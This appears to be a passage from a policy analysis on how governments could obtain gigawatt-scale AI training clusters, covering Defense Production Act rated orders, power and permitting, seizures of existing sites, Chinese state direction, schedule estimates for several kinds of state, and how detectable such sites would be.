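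GE Vernova has at most about three weeks to respond to the order. Under the regulation, which appears in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, it must accept and fill the order regardless of its other orders, and can't charge more than it would for a similar unrated order. It may turn down a customer who won't accept its normal terms of sale. If it can't meet the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can, and existing unrated orders don't justify a later one.

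The company then changes its production schedule. It also has to put the same rating on its orders for parts, so the American foundry that casts the blades must move them up its schedule too. If two rated orders conflict, DX orders come before DO orders, and orders with equal ratings are filled by earliest delivery date. The Commerce Department can step in when a supplier falls behind, under eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*.

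The penalties for disobeying are modest. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), which the American chip foundry SkyWater Technology wrote for its suppliers, lists a $10,000 fine and up to a year in prison under the Act. A court order could hurt a company more by stopping all its other work until it had filled the rated orders.

The government's order would delay other customers. GE Vernova could delay everyone behind the government by the six weeks it needs to make the turbines, or it could give the government the places of a few customers and move those customers to the back of the queue, where they would wait until 2031 or later. The customers affected would mostly be utilities and data-center developers, and the Act protects GE Vernova from paying them damages for delays that the rated order caused.

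Rated orders have displaced civilian customers before. In December 2020, orders for Covid vaccines took production slots at the contract manufacturer Catalent, and Horizon Therapeutics couldn't supply its thyroid eye disease drug Tepezza for several months.

Even at the front of the queue, the government would wait perhaps a year for the turbines and need another year or more to finish the plant. A simple plant without steam turbines might reach full power in two to three years, compared with four to six for an ordinary order. The government could shorten this by taking turbines that were nearly finished, but the original buyers might then have foundations ready and no turbines to install.

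### Power plants, permits and land

The government can also order existing power plants to keep running. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can require generation, transmission and temporary connections during an electricity emergency, usually for 90 days at a time. In March, according to S&P Global, it ordered TransAlta to keep a coal unit available in Centralia, Washington. The unit can produce about 670 MW, half of what a gigawatt-class site needs.

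These orders keep electricity on the grid but don't reserve it for one customer. To use the power for training, the government would still need a connection to the site and a contract with the utility. Repeated 90-day orders are also a weak basis for a cluster that will run for years. A court might also doubt that a government's own new data center was an emergency.

The president can order federal agencies to review a project faster, but an executive order can't override an act of Congress or a state's air permit. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt federal facilities from many pollution rules for a year at a time if doing so is in the paramount national interest. SpaceXAI's turbines in Mississippi wouldn't qualify because they are private. The exemption also doesn't cover federal emission standards for new turbines, so a government plant would still need modern equipment.

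A Senate agreement from 30 September, which Congress hasn't passed, would shorten reviews for everyone. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), it includes a 150-day limit for filing lawsuits, consequences for agencies that miss the existing one- and two-year review deadlines, and wider federal powers to approve transmission lines between states.

Compulsory purchase is faster. If Congress has authorised the project and provided the money, the government can file a declaration in court, deposit its estimate of the land's value and become the owner the same day. The court settles the final price later. During the Second World War, some families at Oak Ridge had only a few weeks to leave. The government already owns suitable land for the campus, so the power is more useful for the pipelines and transmission lines that have to cross hundreds of private properties.

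### Epoch's national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, tried to calculate what the US government could do with these powers and a very large budget. Writing for Epoch AI, they imagined a project that cost as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak, 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year. Over three years, that would pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations:

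0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket accounts for chips delivering 30% more computing per dollar each year for three years. An H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar at 16-bit precision, and the final factor of 2 accounts for faster 8-bit arithmetic. The run lasts 100 days, with the chips at 40% of their peak speed.

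Berg and Ho checked this by extrapolating Nvidia's sales. If the project gathered most of the AI hardware in the United States, it would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips, enough for around 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend.

They put the power requirement at 7.4 GW and argued that it would be less of an obstacle than the chips. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize those orders and build the plants in one place. They estimated that this would cost about $8 billion. The government could instead expand the planned sites at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and take the rest of the power from nearby plants, which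 would use about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania.

The table compares their project with the largest site in late 2026. The last figure for Colossus 2 assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed.

| | Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | Colossus 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 27 million H100e | 1.475 million H100e |
| Power | 7.4 GW including cooling | 1.25 GW of IT power |
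| Training run in 100 days | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 1 × 10²⁸ operations |

The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100 chips in 2026. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

Berg and Ho's power estimate looks much too low. At the ratio of today's Blackwell sites, 27 million H100e would need about 22 GW of IT power, three times their figure. Newer chips would reduce this, but much of the gap seems to come from their calculation. They include the 40% utilisation among their power assumptions, apparently assuming that a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic draws 40% of its maximum power. A training chip draws much more than that because it also uses energy to move data. Without the 40% factor, their estimate would be 18.5 GW.

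Their plan for getting the electricity is also harder than it looked in July 2025. At Bobby Noble's price of $3,000 per kilowatt for new plants, 7.4 GW would cost about $22 billion. The project could afford that, but the price reflects a shortage that money alone can't end quickly. Berg and Ho cite Egypt as evidence that plants can be built fast. Siemens and its partners built 14.4 GW of gas plants there in about three years from 2015, when turbine factories had spare capacity. Congress also let the Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953, although Berg and Ho say the Act can be used to requisition power plants.

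Berg and Ho list several weaknesses in their own analysis. A national project might follow a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips. Engineers would need time for experiments and smaller trial runs before such a large training run, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected. Heavy government buying could raise prices. Berg and Ho also assume ample money and political support, and accept that the project may never happen.

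A government starting at the end of 2026 would have only one year left to meet the paper's deadline. The paper's argument works better for a single gigawatt-class site, which would need about 15% of the gas capacity that developers planned for 2027. A president could probably find that much without disrupting the whole power industry.

### Foreign factories and displaced customers

Legal priority can't produce a turbine or a chip that no factory has capacity to make. Oil refining has the same problem. Analyst Tom Kloza told CBS News, in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, that there was no slack to add production "regardless of political will". This limit matters less for a single site than it would for Berg and Ho's project.

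The Act also doesn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea, but the US government could send the rated order to Nvidia, an American company that already has contracts for their products. Nvidia would have to put the government first when it allocated its finished systems, and the first racks could then arrive within about six months. If the foreign suppliers objected or their governments restricted exports, US law couldn't make them deliver the next batch.

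The United States has security-of-supply arrangements with South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other countries, which let each government ask the other to help speed up important defense orders. These arrangements aren't legally binding, and Taiwan doesn't have one. A long purchase guarantee might work better with SK hynix or Micron, because it would make a new memory plant less risky to build. A new plant could help supply a site planned for 2029 or later, but it would come too late for a site that needs chips in 2027.

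A DX rating would also affect the armed forces, because the cluster would go ahead of most weapons orders that needed the same circuit breakers, optical parts or electricians. With a DO rating, it would compete on equal terms with hundreds of thousands of other military orders. Officials would have to decide whether a training run was more urgent than, for example, radar repairs, and the Pentagon might resist if another department owned the cluster.

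### Taking over a working cluster

A government that took over Colossus 2 would get a cluster that already had power, cooling and experienced operators. This would be much faster than any other option, but the legal method matters.

The easiest option is a rated order for computing time, since the Act covers services as well as goods. The government could order all of the site's capacity for a year while SpaceXAI continued to own and operate it. SpaceXAI rents computing power to Anthropic and Cursor, so it could hardly claim that it doesn't offer this service. A company that uses its cluster only for its own models would have a better argument for refusing.

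Officials have already considered using the Act against an AI company. It was part of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

Taking ownership is harder. The Selective Service Act allows the president to take possession of a factory if its owner refuses to fill a compulsory order for the armed forces. These orders are for "articles or materials", and whether that phrase covers computing is untested. Otherwise, the government would need a new law or a compulsory purchase that Congress had authorised and funded.

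In April 1952, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A government that seized a cluster in the same way could finish a short training run before losing the case, though an early injunction could stop it within days.

Compensation would also be expensive. At Epoch AI's rate, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion to build, and its market value could be higher while accelerators are scarce. After the Army temporarily took over a laundry in Omaha, the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner had to be compensated for the value of the laundry's customer relationships as well as its machines. SpaceXAI would probably make a similar claim. Renting the capacity under a rated order would avoid the purchase price, but a year's rent for a site this size would still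 cost billions.

If the operators cooperated, the handover might take a few days. They would save their running jobs, move their data off the machines and create accounts for the government's team. The team would then need several weeks to adapt its software and test it on part of the site, so a large run could start within one to three months. The chips would already have been through burn-in, and the operators would know which racks cause trouble.

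A government that took over a training site would have little idea how to fix it without the operators. It can't force them to stay, and the displaced laboratories would try to hire them. When the US government took over the railways in December 1917, it kept most of the managers and workers and raised wages. A government would need to do something similar here, with retention bonuses and perhaps a promise to return the site on a fixed date.

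Securing the site would take longer. Thousands of people without security clearances built it, suppliers may have remote access, and commercial customers have used the same network. The government could begin with unclassified work while inspectors searched and accredited one building at a time. Six months to a year seems a reasonable estimate for getting the first building accredited. No inspector could examine every component in a site with hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so the site would probably never be as secure as one the government had designed itself.

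The government would also inherit the site's problems. Colossus 2 still depends on turbines that are the subject of a lawsuit, and a change of operator wouldn't end the case. A smaller country that seized an American company's campus on its territory would have a worse problem, because the US government could cut off software updates and replacement chips.

### How Beijing directs companies

The Chinese government has less need for a law like the Defense Production Act. State companies run the grid, build many of the data centers and own much of the telecoms network, and the Communist Party chooses their senior executives. If Party leaders wanted a site connected first, they would instruct State Grid to do it, rather than issue a rated order that the company could challenge in court.

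Private companies are harder to direct, but officials can pressure them informally. In 2025, regulators told large Chinese technology companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, even though the companies wanted them. Small stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba also give government funds unusual influence over their decisions. In a crisis, China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law allows officials to requisition private property but requires them to compensate the owners, who would have little chance of stopping them in court.

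If Beijing used these powers to give a Chinese state project all of Huawei's Ascend output instead of half, the wait for chips would fall from 33 months to 16 at the 2026 rate. Other Chinese laboratories and state agencies would then get no new Ascends for more than a year.

Taking over existing clusters would help less in China than in the United States, because all the Chinese AI chips sold by early 2026 wouldn't fill one gigawatt-class site. Moving the chips to one campus would also take months. The government could leave them where they are and train across sites, but few teams have done that at scale.

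Political direction can also lead to poor choices of site and hardware. Local governments in China encouraged a wave of data-center building in 2023 and 2024, and many of the new sites then stood largely empty because they were badly located or had unsuitable chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips before its failed attempt to train R2 on them.

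## Putting the parts together: schedules for different states

A government can work on the power supply, the accelerators and the data halls at the same time, so the slowest of the three decides when the site is ready. The work before and after them adds to the total:

T = D + max(P, C, B) + I

D is the time from the decision to build until the government has signed its main contracts and can clear the land. From that point, P is the time it needs to get full power, C is the time it needs to get all the chips, and B is the time it needs to get finished buildings. I is the time to install the last racks and make the cluster work as one machine.

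Only speeding up the slowest task makes a site open sooner. Suppose power takes 24 months, the buildings 21 and the chips 12. Getting the chips in six months wouldn't change the opening date. Getting the power six months sooner would bring it forward by only three months, because the buildings would still take 21.

Parts of D and I can overlap with the rest. A government with the authority to spend can reserve turbines and transformers before it chooses a builder, and crews can fill one building while others are still working on the next. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months were enough to get 50,000 processors running in the first building. I therefore covers only the last building or two. The final tests in each hall must still wait for power and cooling, because the racks can't run at full load without them.

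### The routes compared

The table gives low and high figures, in months, for a site with 1 GW of IT power. M marks a duration based on a finished project or on suppliers' quoted lead times, and A marks an assumption.

| Route | D | Power | Chips | Buildings | I | Total | Task that sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | 12–24 A | 24–72 M | 12–24 A | 21–32 M | 2–4 A | 38–100 (3.2–8.3 years) | Power |
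| Compelling (United States) | 4 M–12 A | 24–36 A | 6–12 A | 21–32 M | 2–4 A | 30–52 (2.5–4.3 years) | Power |
| State production from nothing | 12–24 A | 40–72 M | 120 A–240 M | 21–32 M | 6–12 A | 138–276 (11.5–23 years) | Chips |
| Takeover of a working site | 1–6 A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1–3 A | 2–9 months | Legal order and handover |

The estimate of one to two years for D on the contracting route is consistent with the 13 to 16 months that the US Department of Energy needed to agree its supercomputer contracts. The low figure for power assumes a grid with spare capacity, as at New Carlisle, and the high figure assumes a large gas plant that joins the end of the waiting list for turbines. The time for chips depends on when memory makers allocate part of their output to the order. For the buildings, the low figure is the 21 months that Colossus 2 had taken by November 2026, and the high figure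 is New Carlisle's 32 months. The estimate of two to four months for I assumes a competent team that has already practised on a smaller cluster.

The best contracting case looks optimistic because it would beat Amazon, which needed about 45 months to get from its first talks with electricity companies to a gigawatt at New Carlisle. The Department of Energy's plan for Paducah, which leaves the work to a private developer, runs for about six years from the call for offers to completion. An ordinary ministry would probably take at least that long unless it found a site with power already nearby.

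Legal powers mainly shorten the time before construction starts and the wait for turbines, and they don't make construction itself faster. D can be as short as four months, the time the government took in 1952 to go from an appropriation to construction at Portsmouth. A rated order for turbines cuts the wait for power to two or three years, and one for accelerators could bring the first racks within six months.

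That limits what further compulsion could achieve. If the government also copied SpaceXAI, which assembled 1.3 GW of turbines in 14 months, the best case would fall only from 30 months to 27. To get below 27 months, it would have to build faster than Colossus 2.

The state-production figures are much less certain. The low estimate for the chips, ten years, is double what Rapidus expects to need with an American process and Dutch machines. The high estimate, 20 years, is about how long SMIC took to reach 7 nm. The power figures come from the coal plants that served the uranium enrichment sites, although private companies built most of those plants. I is longer because the government's engineers would be writing software for a chip that nobody had used before. The government could begin the halls and the power plant five years after the fab and still finish them before the fab.

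A takeover skips all three long tasks. Its two-month schedule is close to the pace of a commercial deal in May 2026. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), that capacity was more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia processors, available within the month.

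SpaceX agreed to that deal, though, and its own AI laboratory could keep working at Colossus 2. Anthropic also wanted the capacity largely to serve its customers, and that work is easier to start than one enormous training run. A government acting against the owner's wishes should expect to need closer to nine months. If the work is classified, accrediting the first building could take even longer.

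None of these totals allows for ordinary delays, and the formula tends to underestimate the time needed. If power, chips and buildings each have an even chance of being ready on their planned date, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that all three will be ready on time is one in eight. A government should add half a year to whichever total it chooses as its plan, as the delays at American sites suggest.

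Part of the site can be useful well before the rest is finished. At New Carlisle and Abilene, the first buildings were running 16 months after clearing began. A government that took a year to sign its contracts could therefore have perhaps 100 MW running after two and a half years, provided it had chips and a temporary power supply.

### The same calculation for four kinds of state

The next table applies the formula to the route each kind of state would most likely take if it were in a hurry. The American row repeats the compelling route for comparison.

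| State | D | Power | Chips | Buildings | I | Total | Task that sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 M–12 A | 24–36 A | 6–12 A | 21–32 M | 2–4 A | 30–52 (2.5–4.3 years) | Power |
| China | 3–12 A | 12–24 A | 23–37 A | 21–32 A | 3–12 A | 29–61 (2.4–5.1 years) | Chips |
| Rich state without a chip industry | 6–12 A | 24–36 A | 12–55 A | 27–40 A | 2–4 A | 35–71 (2.9–5.9 years) | Buildings, or export licences |
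| Other state under export controls | 6–12 A | 40–72 M | 120 A–240 M | 21–32 M | 6–12 A | 132–264 (11–22 years) | Chips |

The United States has Nvidia, a large turbine maker and a law that can put government orders first at both. It's also the only country where a government could take over a gigawatt site. Its weak point is getting power, which is also a problem for companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centers in different countries and found that the time it takes to get power mattered most, ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. Countries where projects wait in permit and grid queues did much worse. The model measures returns to investors, which a government may not care about, but the same queues would delay a public site.

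The American schedule assumes the government accepts imported parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a US national project might work, warns that existing components could carry Chinese implants into the data center. It also says moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A government that insisted on domestic chips, packaging and electrical equipment would therefore lose most of the time it saved by jumping the queues.

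### China's chips and a Gulf state's licences

In China, D can be short because the Party leadership can instruct state companies directly. Power takes one to two years if State Grid connects the site to capacity it is already adding instead of building a new plant. The chips take longer. Huawei would need 16 to 33 months at its 2026 rate, but that rate relies partly on foreign memory that is running out, so the time for chips has to be calculated.

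Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM can support about 120,000 H100e of Huawei accelerators in 2026 and just under a million in 2028. Steady growth between those years would give about 350,000 in 2027. If the government took all the accelerators produced from January 2027, it would have 1.2 million H100e after 23 months. If it took half, and output stayed at the 2028 level afterwards, it would need 37 months. Faster growth after 2028 or using Huawei's chips with slower memory would shorten the 37 months.

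Counting only arithmetic also slightly understates the value of Huawei's chips. By memory speed, its 2028 output would equal about 2.8 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The wait would be shorter for work that spends more time moving data than calculating, but large training runs are usually limited by arithmetic.

Construction could still delay the Chinese schedule. With Huawei's chips the site needs at least 2.5 GW of IT power, and a single project that grew at Amazon's rate of 57 MW a month would take 44 months to add that much. The schedule in the table depends on the government working on several campuses or building groups at once. The site would be much larger than Alibaba's at Zhangbei, which is bigger than Horinger and had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. China's allowance for I is also wide because Z.ai has reportedly trained a strong model entirely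 on Ascends, but DeepSeek failed with the same family of chips.

For a rich state without a chip industry, the best example is the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* follows a campus in Abu Dhabi where clearing began in June 2025. The state has commercial partners there, since OpenAI will use the campus and the Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips, but the construction schedule is still informative.

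Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have its first 200 MW in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028, 31 months after clearing began. Its optimistic case is the third quarter of 2027. In October 2025, G42 expected the full build-out in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That would be 40 months after clearing began. A similar data center in Ajman, another of the emirates, is more than a year late. Masdar's solar and battery project in Abu Dhabi suggests that a desert state can have power within two or three years, though the project isn't finished.

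Export licences could take longer than either. Reported agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the Emirates. At that rate, the 460,000 Blackwell processors for a gigawatt site would take 55 months to acquire. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100e at the campus in January 2028, equivalent to roughly 800,000 Blackwells. That would require a larger allowance, much more powerful chips, or both. Newer chips provide more computing power under the same allowance, so 55 months is probably near the upper limit for a state that stays on good terms with Washington.

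A state under export controls that isn't China has almost none of these options. It can build halls, and it can burn coal in steam plants that need no imported gas turbines, but it has no source of accelerators. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China. Smuggling can supply a laboratory or a modest cluster, but a gigawatt site needs about $26 billion of servers and network equipment. Epoch AI calls it implausible that Huawei could smuggle $40 billion of memory in a year, even though Huawei has an established industry and many intermediaries. The 11 to 22 years in the table are therefore mostly the time needed to create a chip industry, and building the data center adds little. If China had chips to spare and was willing to sell them, the wait could fall to roughly that of China itself.

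### The largest site keeps growing

A gigawatt site will compare less well with the world's largest sites by the time any of these states has one. Epoch AI found in a June 2026 analysis that the computing power of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports slower growth in electrical power, with the record doubling every ten months. Computing power grows faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

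The table extends these trends from Colossus 2 in November 2026, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. The third column assumes that the state's chips are as good as the leader's, so only power matters. The fourth assumes that the state has 1.2 million H100e of 2026 chips. The last column again assumes chips as good as the leader's, but also assumes that the power record doubles every 20 months.

| Site finished after | Leader's IT power, doubling every 10 months | 1 GW site with the leader's chips | 1 GW site with 2026 chips | With the leader's chips, doubling every 20 months |
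|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.6 GW | 15% | 7.5% | 35% |
| 4 years | 35 GW | 2.9% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 8 years | 970 GW | 0.1% | 0.006% | 2.9% |

At 15% of the leader's computing power, a training run that takes the leader 100 days would take almost two years. At 0.7%, the state couldn't meaningfully compete with the leader, though it could still train models like those at the frontier several years earlier.

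The last row also shows why the ten-month trend is not a reliable forecast for eight years. A 970 GW site would use about twice as much electricity as the whole United States does now. The trend has to slow long before then, and there are signs that it may do so soon.

Epoch AI expects the largest planned site, Microsoft's 2.3 GW Fairwater campus, to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be over 4 GW by then. Going from Colossus 2 to Fairwater in about a year and a half means doubling every 20 months, the rate used in the last column. OpenAI's plan for about 8 GW at Portsmouth by 2032 implies an even slower rate, doubling roughly every two years. But Epoch AI includes planned sites only after construction has started, so its list could still be missing a larger site that opens in late 2028.

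Computing power may stay on trend for longer. Epoch AI expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to trend around the end of that year. It projected 3.5 million H100e at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. A site with 1.2 million H100e would have about a third of Hyperion's projected computing power.

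However, plans often shrink. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW will go ahead and half of those will reach their planned capacity, leaving only a quarter of the planned power in active use. Money might also become a limit. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, although its study of Anthropic suggests that financing isn't the immediate obstacle.

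The seven-month figure is rough because it rests on ten observations. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that varied the data within their likely errors, and most gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. At those rates, a site with 2026 chips would be at 2.9% to 0.1% of the leader after four years. The largest site also isn't necessarily the largest training cluster, since owners can divide one campus among several users or join several campuses for one training run.

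On the slower 20-month pace, an American government site finished after two and a half years would have 28% of the leader's power, and one finished after 4.3 years would have 13%. To match the leader, a government would have to plan for the leader's size on opening day and order about 3.5 to 7.5 times as much of everything. But if an agreement stopped companies from building sites larger than those they had in November 2026, a 1 GW site would have 80% of the leader's power whenever it opened, and even a slow state programme could become important.

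### How hard a gigawatt is to hide

A government that wanted to keep a site this large secret would have great difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a review of ways to check compliance with AI treaties, rates satellite images as a highly feasible way to spot new data centers, fabs and power infrastructure, usable in less than a year. But the images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, and they may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings unless the cooling equipment identifies them.

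Heat is a second clue. A data center's chips and cooling run around the clock, so its temperature may stay within a narrow range all day, which infrared images can detect. Putting the halls underground would hide the roofs, but the site would still have to release a gigawatt of heat, and intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction.

It would also need a large substation and high-voltage lines, or its own power plant. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification and enforcement methods, considers it relatively easy to avoid power monitoring at any scale by generating electricity off the grid. The utility then has no unusual customer to report. At a gigawatt, though, observers can look for the power plant itself. Cleanview could count SpaceXAI's 59 turbines in Southaven from satellite images. The review also recommends using power data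 and images together, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an odd amount of power.

Small clusters, by contrast, have no power signature that an outsider could recognise. A facility with 1,000 H100e draws about 1 MW, roughly as much as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. Dividing a gigawatt into 10 MW sites would take a hundred of them, increasing the number of data centers that large worldwide by 8% to 30%. Nobody has publicly shown a frontier training run across so many sites, and a state that divided its chips this way would probably give up the single large machine it wanted.

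Suppliers and workers could also reveal the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes overlapping checks that combine satellite images with suppliers' records, social media posts, news reports and inspections of suspicious sites. A gigawatt site would need thousands of builders and about a month of Nvidia's output, so it would leave plenty of records. The paper also suggests comparing a site with its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms.

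No completed secret project of this kind is public, so there is no measured figure for how much delay secrecy would add. It would lengthen almost every part of the formula, because the government would have fewer builders and suppliers to choose from, would have to vet more people, and couldn't buy openly in markets where early customers get the best places in the queue. If the state made its own chips, the fabs would also be large and visible. Only a takeover could stay fairly quiet, because it needs no construction. Colossus 1 would look much the same from above whichever company was using it, although the displaced customers and the operators would notice the change.

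We can't tell from published counts how much undeclared capacity governments already have. As of March 2026, Epoch AI had located about 5.2 million H100e in working data centers, while suppliers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025. The 15 million not located would be enough for 12 gigawatt-class sites. Most of that capacity is probably in smaller data centers owned by companies, but Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and could have missed a large site abroad.

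The limit is tighter for China because the domestic AI chips sold by early 2026 wouldn't fill one gigawatt-class site, so a hidden one would have needed a large number of foreign chips. A secret government cluster with tens of thousands of accelerators is much more plausible, and neither the satellite images nor the sales figures can rule it out.
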